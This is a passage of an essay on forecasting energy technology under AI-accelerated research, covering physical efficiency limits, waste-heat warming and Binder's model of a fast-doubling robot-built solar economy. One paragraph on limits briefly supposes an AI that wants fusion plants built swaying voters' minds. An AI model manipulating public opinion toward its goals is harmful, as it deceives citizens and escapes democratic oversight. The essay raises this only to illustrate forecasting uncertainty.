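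A lower bound on what designers will be able to build also doesn't show what they will choose to build. Epoch AI mentions work by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks. Today's solar capacity would need fewer than four doublings to reach DNV's forecast for 2060. If robots could build solar at anything like Binder's rate, construction speed would hardly limit its share in 2060. Demand, land, politics and whatever else the robots could build would limit it instead.

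One incautious assumption can make such a bound unreliable. In the 1998 debate, Hanson quoted a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which human-equivalent computers take over computer design. They need two years to double computing speed, then one year, then six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky called this pessimistic because the computers only think faster, not better. He later said it was an illustration, not a plausible forecast.

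Hanson objected that progress in the scenario is proportional to the thinking that goes into it. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not improved correspondingly faster, and he doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the time needed. The equivalent mistake for a fusion plant would be to assume that a billion experts could test a reactor wall a million times faster than a thousand could.

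### Where the conditions fail

Forecasters may not know what AI designers, or the people who direct them, want, but they can still make some predictions. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, someone who found superconducting cables in a well-designed alien machine could guess that they carried power without knowing what the power was for. Most ambitious goals require energy, so a forecaster can reasonably expect capable AIs and their owners to want a lot of cheap energy. That supports a forecast of high demand, but it is weak evidence about which sources will supply it.

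Even a clearly stated goal can mislead a forecaster. A designer told to minimise the levelised cost of solar power might put every panel in a desert and leave someone else to pay for storage and power lines. The levelised cost would approach its minimum, but the electricity bill for a household in Oslo would not. Yampolskiy argues that most routes to any desirable goal have bad side effects, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the result may still be wrong about the side effects.

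AI abilities are also uneven, as Epoch AI concedes. AI nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier while people still had to help with most of Google DeepMind's code changes. If future AIs are superb at plasma physics but poor at finding out why a prototype leaks, they don't meet Epoch AI's assumption. A weaker form of the argument can still hold, because human experts can still find the leak. For that task, the forecaster should assume only as many experts as exist, which could make the latest date years later.

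Unevenness can also make forecasts wrong in the other direction. Yudkowsky notes that an AI which is less capable than people overall may still surprise them if it searches among options that people handle badly. Surprises in energy technology could therefore come before superintelligence. For example, a program that screens millions of battery materials could find one that no chemist would have tried, long before AI is better than chemists at chemistry.

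Limits are easiest to trust in domains that scientists understand well. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that we can be confident even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand the physics behind them. Scientists understand human psychology much less well, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The energy system depends on both physical science and human psychology. An AI that wanted a country to build fusion plants might find it easier to change voters' minds than to make the plants cheaper, and we could not use physics to predict how far it could sway them.

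A more general reason for doubt is that our understanding of the laws of the universe is probably wrong or incomplete. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, even though their brains were like ours. New physics could let designers get below the floor a forecaster calculated, or unforeseen obstacles, such as a reactor wall that crumbles after three years, could keep them well above it.

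## What physical limits rule out

Even if forecasters can't guess what a superhuman engineer will design, they can calculate physical limits that apply to any design. For example, good solar panels now turn about 25% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, and physicists have calculated that a perfect panel with two light-absorbing layers would turn about 46%. So in 2060, a two-layer panel could deliver at most about 1.84 times as much electricity per square metre (46/25) as a good panel does now. If it cost the same per square metre to make and install as today's panels, its electricity would cost at least about 54% as much as theirs.

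People use "limit" for three things. A physical limit follows from the laws of nature alone. A design limit also depends on assumptions about how a device works, so an engineer can get past it by building a device that works differently. A conjectured limit is one that experts believe in but nobody has derived. The 46% figure is a design limit, because a panel could have three layers.

### Heat engines and wind turbines

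Coal, gas and nuclear power stations are heat engines. They take in heat at a high temperature, turn some of it into work and release the rest at a lower temperature. A fusion plant that boiled water would do the same.

The limit comes from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder) never falls. An engine that takes heat *Q*₁ from a source at absolute temperature *T*₁ lowers the source's entropy by *Q*₁/*T*₁. When it releases heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂, it raises the entropy of the surroundings by *Q*₂/*T*₂. The rise must be at least as large as the fall, so the engine has to release at least *Q*₁ × *T*₂/*T*₁. Whatever is left can become work, which gives Carnot's limit:

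maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

An engine that took in heat at 1,500°C (1,773 kelvins) and released it at 15°C (288 kelvins) could be at most 84% efficient. Taking in heat at 2,000°C would raise the limit only to 87%.

The most efficient gas-fired plant is at Keadby in England, where Siemens Energy reached 64.18% in May 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. The plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Siemens Energy's competitor GE held the record with 62.22% in 2016 and 63.08% in 2018. GE has said that raising a plant's efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development, but the record rose by about two percentage points between 2016 and 2024, more than twice that pace. No plant will reach Carnot's limit of 84%, because an engine would have to run infinitely slowly to do so.

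A wind turbine gets its energy by slowing the air. If it stopped the air completely, no more could get through, and if it didn't slow the air at all, it would gain nothing. Let *a* be the speed of the air behind the turbine as a fraction of its speed in front. The air passes through the rotor at the average of these two speeds, and each kilogram gives up a fraction 1 − *a*² of its kinetic energy. The turbine therefore captures

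½(1 + *a*)(1 − *a*²)

of the energy in a stream of undisturbed wind as wide as the rotor. This is largest when *a* is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%. The German physicist Albert Betz published the result in 1919. Large modern turbines reach 45 to 50% in favourable winds. Betz's limit applies to each square metre that the blades sweep, so manufacturers can still get more from a turbine by making its blades longer.

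### Solar cells

A conventional solar cell has a single junction between two layers of semiconductor. Its material has a band gap, the least energy that a particle of light needs to free an electron. A particle with less energy produces no electricity. A particle with more energy frees an electron, but the excess turns into heat.

In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser multiplied three fractions to find the maximum efficiency of such a cell. With a band gap like silicon's, these losses leave about 44% of the energy in sunlight. The cell's voltage is about 77% of what the band gap would allow, because some electrons fall back and give off light again. Drawing a useful current lowers the voltage further and leaves about 86.5% of the remainder. The product, 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.865, is about 29%, and Shockley and Queisser published 30%. Later calculations, using the measured spectrum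 of sunlight and the best possible band gap, put the limit at 33.7%.

Silicon's efficiency limit is lower, at about 29.4%, because its electrons also lose energy to one another. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) reached 28.13% with a silicon cell in April, so silicon alone can gain at most about 1.3 percentage points more.

A tandem cell adds a second layer with a different band gap, which uses some of the energy that a single layer would waste. Estimates of the efficiency limit for two ideal layers run from about 42% to 46%, partly because they assume different solar spectra. In July, LONGi (2026) reached 35.5% with a layer of perovskite, a type of crystal, on top of silicon. The company puts the limit for this pair at 43%. The 35.5% result is for a small laboratory cell, and the best complete tandem module has reached 31.4%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for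 silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

LONGi's tandem record has risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year since November 2023, when it was 33.9%. At that pace it would reach 43% in about 2039. With research ten times faster, it would get there in late 2027. Both dates are likely to be too early, because progress will probably slow as the record approaches 43%, but neither pace would take this kind of cell above 43% by 2060.

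### Storage and materials

The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold. If each atom of the active material gives up *n* electrons at voltage *V*, the most energy it can store per kilogram is

*nFV*/*M*

where *F* is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and *M* is the mass of a mole of the material in kilograms. Lithium gives up one electron at about 3 volts when it combines with oxygen, and a mole of it weighs only 0.00694 kilograms. That works out at 42 megajoules, or about 11.6 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of lithium. The battery gets heavier as it takes in oxygen, and counting that weight brings the figure down to about 3.5. Good lithium-ion cells now store roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A flywheel or a tank of compressed air doesn't avoid the limit, because chemical bonds hold it together and it will burst if it stores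 too much.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material. Iron ore is mainly iron oxide. Splitting a mole of it into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 0.112 kilograms of iron, so the minimum is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. The same calculation for aluminium gives 29 megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer usually requires extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which makes the plant more expensive.

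The table compares these limits with today's best results.

| | Limit | Best today | Most that is left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant taking in heat at 1,500°C | 84% | 64.2% | 1.3 times the electricity |
| Wind turbine with one rotor | 59.3% | about 50% | 1.2 times the electricity |
| Silicon solar cell | 29.4% | 28.1% | 1.05 times the electricity |
| Silicon and perovskite tandem cell | 43% | 35.5% | 1.2 times the electricity |
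| Lithium battery, per kilogram | 3.5 kWh | about 0.3 kWh | about 12 times the storage |
| Making iron, per kilogram | 6.6 MJ | up to about 13 MJ | about half the energy |
| Making aluminium, per kilogram | 29 MJ | up to about 58 MJ | about half the energy |

For some materials, the chemical minimum doesn't help predict how much energy production will use. Copper's minimum is below zero because most copper ore contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than separating the metal takes. But miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and the energy for that has little to do with chemistry. Titanium producers use far more energy than the minimum, and every attempt to replace their process has failed.

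### Sunlight and waste heat

Other limits apply to the energy system as a whole. One is the sunlight that reaches land, which averages roughly 180 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. Across the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, that comes to about 27,000 terawatts, while people use about 18 terawatts of energy in all forms. At 25% efficiency, the 28.1 terawatts of solar capacity in DNV's forecast for 2060 would need about 112,000 square kilometres of panels, which is roughly the area of Bulgaria, or less than 0.1% of the world's land.

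Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add more, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

The amount of warming follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which a body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If people release extra heat equal to a fraction *f* of this, the average surface temperature has to rise from 288 kelvins to about 288 × (1 + *f*)^¼ before the outgoing radiation balances the sunlight and the extra heat. The 18 terawatts people release today would cause about 0.01°C of warming. It would take about 1,700 terawatts to cause 1°C, 5,200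 to cause 3°C, and 221,000 to bring the surface to the boiling point of water.

The table shows how long energy use would take to reach those levels if all of it came from sources that add heat.

| Yearly growth in energy use | 1°C of warming | 3°C of warming | Surface boils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | 570 years | 950 years |
| 2.3% | 200 years | 250 years | 410 years |
| 10% | 48 years | 59 years | 99 years |
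| 30% | 17 years | 22 years | 36 years |

This simple model keeps the greenhouse effect fixed and leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice, so the warming would probably come sooner. The physicist Thomas Murphy assumed 2.3% annual growth, which multiplies energy use by ten each century, and also found that the surface would boil after just over 400 years. He meant to show that past growth can't continue, and UC San Diego, where he works, stresses that he wasn't making a prediction. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, put 3°C of warming about 320 years away. He assumed that energy use grows by 1% a year in rich countries and by 5% elsewhere until the two are equal.

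*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) found that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from fuels on the planet. After 1,000 years at that rate, today's energy use would have grown to about 377,000 terawatts, roughly twice all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People relying on sunlight would have to collect the rest in space and bring it down, which would add heat just as fusion does.

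These limits don't matter to an ordinary forecast for 2060, but they could if AI speeds up growth. Some economists think AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year. If energy use grew that fast from 2030, waste heat alone would cause 3°C of warming by about 2052. Switching to solar power wouldn't help for long, because panels with 25% efficiency on every square metre of land would produce about 6,700 terawatts, and demand would pass that within another year or so. Energy use could not keep growing at that pace until 2060 unless much of the growth took place off the Earth.

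### How engineers get past design limits

LONGi's tandem cell passed the 33.7% limit for single-junction cells in November 2023, according to a company announcement carried by AAP. More expensive cells had already passed it, including one from the German institute Fraunhofer ISE that reached 47.6% in 2022 with four junctions and concentrated sunlight. None of these cells broke a law of physics, because the limit depends on assumptions that Shockley and Queisser made when they calculated it. They assumed that the cell has one junction, that the sunlight is unconcentrated, that each particle of light frees one electron, and that any excess energy is lost as heat. Engineers can try to design cells that avoid each of these conditions.

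Other limits also depend on assumptions that don't always hold. Betz assumed that the wind slows evenly across a single thin rotor. A second rotor behind the first can capture some of the energy left in the air, and a more general calculation puts the maximum at two thirds. Carnot's limit applies to engines that run on heat, so it doesn't cover fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity without burning it. The minimum energy for making iron assumes that the process starts with ore. Melting scrap takes much less energy because there is no oxide to split.

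A forecaster can guard against this by using a looser limit. A panel that is 25% efficient today could improve by a factor of 1.2 under the limit for silicon, 1.3 under the limit for any single junction, and 1.7 under the limit for a silicon and perovskite tandem. With infinitely many layers, the efficiency limit is 68.7% in ordinary sunlight, which allows a factor of 2.7, and 86.8% in concentrated sunlight, which allows 3.5. Conservation of energy allows a factor of four. As with Rescher's tree, the safest range is also the widest, but even that range spans only a factor of four, and few forecasts for 2060 are that precise.

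### Prices and winners

Even a forecaster who knew a technology's exact efficiency limit would have little idea how far its price could fall. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. If the modules of 1956 were only 5% efficient, the rise to today's 25% would account for only a factor of five. The remaining factor of nearly 500 came from making each square metre more cheaply.

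Physical limits are also measured in joules and kilograms, so converting them into money requires a price. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes at least 29 megajoules, or about 8 kilowatt-hours. At the $0.021 per kilowatt-hour that DNV once forecast for solar power in 2050, that much electricity would cost 17 cents. If electricity became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall below 2 cents. A floor on the price of solar power therefore depends partly on the price of the energy used to make the panels, which may itself come from solar power. Calculating energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it, avoids this circularity. For a minimal solar system designed close to these physical limits, it could be days or weeks.

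The laws of physics allow solar, fission and fusion each to supply far more electricity than DNV expects from all sources together in 2060, so physical limits don't determine which will supply the most. Physical limits do rule out some sources at a much larger scale. Hydropower, for example, could not dominate in an economy a hundred times the size of today's, because rivers don't carry enough energy. Cost, grids and politics will affect whether solar reaches DNV's 46% long before the supply of sunlight does.

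The limit on batteries is also too far above current performance to narrow most forecasts. Lithium could store up to twelve times as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries do, but knowing this helps little in predicting the batteries of 2040. It helps even less for grid batteries, because their weight hardly matters.

### A conjecture that AI disproved

Computer scientists had a well-known limit of their own until October 2026. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Checking every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but the number of steps they all took still grew exponentially with *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the same is true of every possible method, a claim called the Exponential Time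 Hypothesis. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic then found methods that disproved it. The exponent in their running time grows slightly more slowly than *n*, in proportion to

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results that had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under a weaker conjecture from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. The weaker conjecture allows the new methods but rules out an exponent of *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1.

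The new methods also have no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even with the paper's improvements to the method, the smallest such problem has about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to predict how long computers would take to solve practical problems would still have been right.

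The main evidence for the hypothesis was that able people had looked for a much faster method for decades and failed. AI acceleration weakens this kind of evidence, because AI can search much harder than people have. The evidence had not convinced everyone. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher at MIT, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. He told the news agency AFP, in the interview published by The Standard, that he felt vindicated.

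The second law of thermodynamics has much better support than some beliefs about the limits of energy technology. Physicists can explain the law from the statistics of huge numbers of particles, and engineers test it whenever they run an engine. The beliefs about technology rest mainly on failed searches. Nobody has found a cheap, low-energy way to make titanium, or a material that carries current without loss at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but neither would break a known physical law. Forecasters who treat these failures as permanent are relying on a conjectured limit, and they would do better to give each breakthrough a probability.

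### Whether limits flatten progress

Ray Kurzweil claims that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, people invent a new one that gets past it. This holds for the limits of a particular design but not for physical limits, as the history of lighting shows. Lighting became about 1,000 times more efficient over about 500 years as people went from candles to LEDs, according to *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), a blog post about a paper by Murphy. No improvement to the candle could have achieved that. But LEDs already turn about 30% of their electricity into light, and no lamp of any kind can give out more light energy than the energy it takes in, so lighting can become only about three times more efficient than it is now.

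David Deutsch claims that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit once they know how. This fits the evidence better because it allows for physical limits. But it is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because it includes no dates and people may never build some of the things they could. A solar panel with fifty layers might get close to 68.7% efficiency, but if it cost ten times as much as a two-layer panel, hardly anyone would buy it.

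Others expect progress to flatten as technologies approach their limits, as with gas turbines, iron and aluminium. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute, often between natural scientists and economists, over whether the growth of whole economies will flatten too. One side argues that finite resources constrain growth, and the other that people can become more productive or substitute one resource for another.

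The efficiency of silicon solar cells is flattening, but their prices fell enormously for reasons that had little to do with efficiency. A limit on one measure of a technology doesn't stop progress on the others, so a forecaster has to check each one separately.

AI acceleration would make each curve flatten sooner. Lighting became about 1.4% more efficient each year over those 500 years. The remaining threefold improvement would take about 80 years at that pace, and about eight years at ten times that pace. If research speeds up that much, a forecaster could be more confident about lamp efficiency in 2060 than about lamp efficiency in 2030, because lamps would be near their physical limit by 2060.

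## Designing a future energy system from known physics

Physical limits rule out some designs, but a planner may also want to know how good a design could get. Exploratory engineering tries to work this out from known physics before anyone can build the technology. It doesn't require predicting whether or when anyone will build it.

### Rockets, satellites and molecular machines

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before the first one reached space. As Epoch AI recounts, he derived an equation for a rocket's motion and used it to compare fuels. In modern notation it is

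*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so even without air resistance the rocket has to start with about 12 times its final mass. Gunpowder gives roughly 1 kilometre per second, and the rocket would have to start with 73,000 times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel might work and gunpowder would not, although nobody yet knew how to build a liquid-fuelled engine.

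Arthur C. Clarke proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them could relay telephone and television signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke was right about the orbit and what satellites could do there, but he got their design wrong, imagining space stations with living quarters for a crew.

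The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the term "exploratory engineering". In *Nanosystems* (1992) he designed gears, bearings and arms a few billionths of a metre across, and calculated how accurately they could put molecules together despite the shaking caused by heat. He chose parts that were easy to analyse and left large safety margins, because he wanted to show that such machines were possible rather than find the best design. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that the arms would be too thick for the space they had to work in and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already assemble proteins with molecular machinery. Nobody has built a general-purpose factory like the one he described, so his main claim remains untested.

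Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed a still more ambitious system in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They took a 1980s design for a probe that could land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onwards. To power the launches, they proposed taking Mercury apart over about three decades and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining for the next ones, so the number of collectors would grow exponentially. They concluded that within decades people could begin a project to settle the entire reachable universe.

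Epoch AI admits that it picked examples such as rockets and satellites to illustrate its point, and that the method's record might look much worse with all the failures included. A fair test would include every design that engineers worked out decades ahead, whether or not it succeeded. It would also have to separate designs that got the physics wrong from designs that people decided not to build. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, American physicists on Project Orion designed a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions. Their calculations may well have been sound, but a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and nobody has built the ship.

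### Adding assumptions about AI

Exploratory engineers usually don't estimate how long the work would take if AI did it. Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. One could assume, for instance, that each AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a type of Nvidia chip.
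3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The forecaster then changes the assumptions and repeats the estimate. Epoch AI, for example, asks how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many human-level AIs working at human speed, and how much sooner if they worked a hundred times faster. If the two answers were nearly the same because experiments took up most of the time, forecasters would not need to settle how fast the AIs think.

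The only person Epoch AI could name who had publicly done this kind of analysis was Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Binder estimates how fast machines could copy a finished energy system but, in an important departure from the procedure, leaves out how long the system would take to develop.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

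In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast the whole economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work but every industry kept its present methods. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and figures for the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

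Consider an economy with a single industry, which makes machines. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of parts, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires a dollar's worth of equipment to produce. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 50 cents goes into new equipment. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles every 1.4 years. For many industries the balance becomes

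*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists every industry's output, *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, *K* the equipment it needs, and *g* is the growth rate. Binder solves for the mix of industries that grows fastest, using a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%.

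The table adds one complication at a time. It assumes that factories run around the clock, with stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining that needs twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
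| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be useless without workers to staff them. Binder's robots cost $30,000 each. A robot working day and night in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn that back in six weeks.

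He writes in the shorter article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but his own tables don't quite support this. With costs ten times higher, the growth rate in the second row of the table falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but this is a large change.

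Growth could also be faster than in the table. Industry chose its present methods when labour was expensive, so it uses a lot of machinery to save labour. With cheap robot labour, some older methods would let the economy grow faster, because they needed less machinery for each tonne of steel or aluminium. Binder compared American methods going back to 1947 and also removed things that only human workers need, such as offices. He estimates that these changes and others like them could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology.

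The economy couldn't grow this fast straight away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest route from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one while keeping consumption at or above its present level. He measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

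DNV's forecast of total electricity in 2060 is about 2.7 times what the world used in 2024. If the whole world followed the first of these paths, it would pass that figure between five and six years after full automation. A forecaster who expects full automation by 2050 should doubt DNV's total as well as solar's share of it, even if solar panels don't improve.

Energy is also the hardest part of the economy to expand. Binder calculates that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Burning coal and gas on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate, so he models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With solar plants and four-hour batteries at the costs projected for 2030, the economy's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 before accounting for any delays. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder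 agreed and designed a new system.

### A solar farm built to last a year

Binder judges an energy system by its energy payback time. In the electrified economy with present-day solar plants, the power industry's payback time is about 1.6 years, counting the electricity that all its suppliers use. On a similar measure, steelmakers need less than three weeks to produce the steel needed to replace their own mills.

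The payback time limits how fast an energy system can grow. If a system needs *T* years to produce the energy for a copy of itself, its growth rate can't exceed 1/*T*, even if energy is the only constraint. The doubling time is at least 0.69 × *T*, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. This minimum is shorter than *T* because each new part can help build the next as soon as it is running.

To shorten the payback time, Binder designs every part to last only one year. Solar panels today have to survive 25 years of weather, which accounts for most of their weight. In a system that doubles every few weeks, hardly any of the panels are old, so durability is mostly wasted.

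Binder's panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, enough to absorb nearly all the light they can use. Thin coatings keep out moisture and resist scratches.

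Making a square metre of this film takes 4.08 megajoules, about half of it for the plastic. Binder assumes that the panel is 25% efficient and that a sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. After losing a fifth of its output to dust, heat and other causes, each square metre of panel delivers an average of 40 watts. It would therefore generate as much energy as was used to make it in 4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

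The panel needs wires, however. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission to the city or factory. For a given power and loss, doubling the voltage cuts the required cross-sectional area of the line to a quarter, but a higher voltage also needs taller towers. Binder settles on plus and minus 500,000 volts relative to the ground, with bare aluminium lines on steel towers. Making a 1,000-kilometre line takes about 0.44 megajoules for each watt it carries, more than four times as much as making the panel that produces the watt.

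He stores energy for the night in iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into iron, and discharging turns the iron into a kind of rust. The ore costs almost nothing, but a battery that delivers one megajoule takes 3.8 megajoules to make, and it returns only about 55% of the energy used to charge it. Lithium batteries waste much less energy but need about ten times as much material. The design has enough storage to supply its average output for about 12 hours.

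| For each watt delivered 1,000 km away, day and night | Energy to make it (megajoules) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 17% |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.572 | 64% |
| Storage | 0.174 | 19% |
| Total | 0.90 | 100% |

The panels take more energy to make here than they would alone because the field has to be larger to make up for losses in the batteries and wires. At one watt, the system takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to produce 0.90 megajoules. If factories could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would be 3.4 days. If only the panels took no energy to make, it would fall from 10.4 days to about nine, since most of the energy goes into making the equipment that moves and stores electricity.

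### From payback time to doubling time

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every 7.2 days if nothing else held it back. But on average, the energy to build new equipment is used 2.4 days before that equipment generates any electricity. Refining copper, for example, takes about a week, and a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Such delays matter more when growth is this fast, because the energy could have gone into building something that was already growing. They raise the doubling time to 8.7 days.

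The system also needs factories. Building an electrolytic cell to make aluminium for the power lines takes about 2.6 terajoules. In a year the cell produces 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take 62 terajoules to make, so after about 16 days it has used as much energy as it took to build. The energy used to build it would hardly matter in an ordinary economy, where the cell would run for years. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old and have produced little aluminium, so the energy used to build them adds much more to the total per tonne.

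Binder estimates this break-even time for 36 processes, multiplies each by the process's contribution to the payback time, and adds the products to get 154 days squared. The growth rate *g*, per day, then has to satisfy

*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the original payback time of 10.4 days. Including factory construction time and supply delays raises the doubling time to 16 days.

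| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Batteries let the long-distance system grow faster because the line can run steadily. Without them, the line would have to carry the whole day's energy in the hours around noon and would need about 2.5 times as much conductor. Using the power on site would allow faster growth, but only if people and factories moved to the panels.

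Delivery times affect the doubling time much less than one might expect. In all four designs, it stays between about ten days and a month even if each step in the supply chain adds as much as 12 days of waiting.

If the growth stopped, robots would have to replace everything once a year. With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, the system would use only about 3% of its yearly output to rebuild itself. An ordinary solar plant with a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years uses 4%. Frequent replacement would be a bigger problem for scarce materials than for energy.

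### Copper, iodine and caesium

By Binder's figures, building enough of his system to deliver the 18 terawatts people now use would take 15.9 million tonnes of copper, 1.6 million tonnes of iodine and about 60,000 tonnes of caesium. The iodine and caesium go into the perovskite layers, and most of the copper goes into cables and converters.

Caesium would run short first. Companies know of at most 190,000 tonnes they could mine profitably, enough for about 60 terawatts. Iodine reserves would run out at about 70 terawatts, less than four times present energy use. Seawater contains far more iodine, though it would cost more to extract. Binder thinks designers could find a perovskite without caesium, but he doesn't specify one. If they couldn't find one and nobody recycled the panels, replacing an 18-terawatt system every year would use up the caesium reserves in a little over three years.

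Copper reserves would be enough for a system delivering about 1,100 terawatts, and all known copper resources for one delivering about 1,700. Binder calculates that panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, so known copper would run out with less than a third of the land covered. This contradicts his claim that copper would become scarce only after panels covered most of it. Aluminium could replace copper in many uses, though Binder notes that it would make motors and transformers about 30% larger. A copper shortage at nearly a hundred times present energy use is irrelevant to most forecasts for 2060, but the caesium shortage would matter much sooner.

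### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is about how fast robots could multiply and does not design an energy system. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes the work as a rough note and expects three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate comes from multiplying rough guesses of a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for moving office workers into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots take over and build more robots, and in the third, very small machines do the building.

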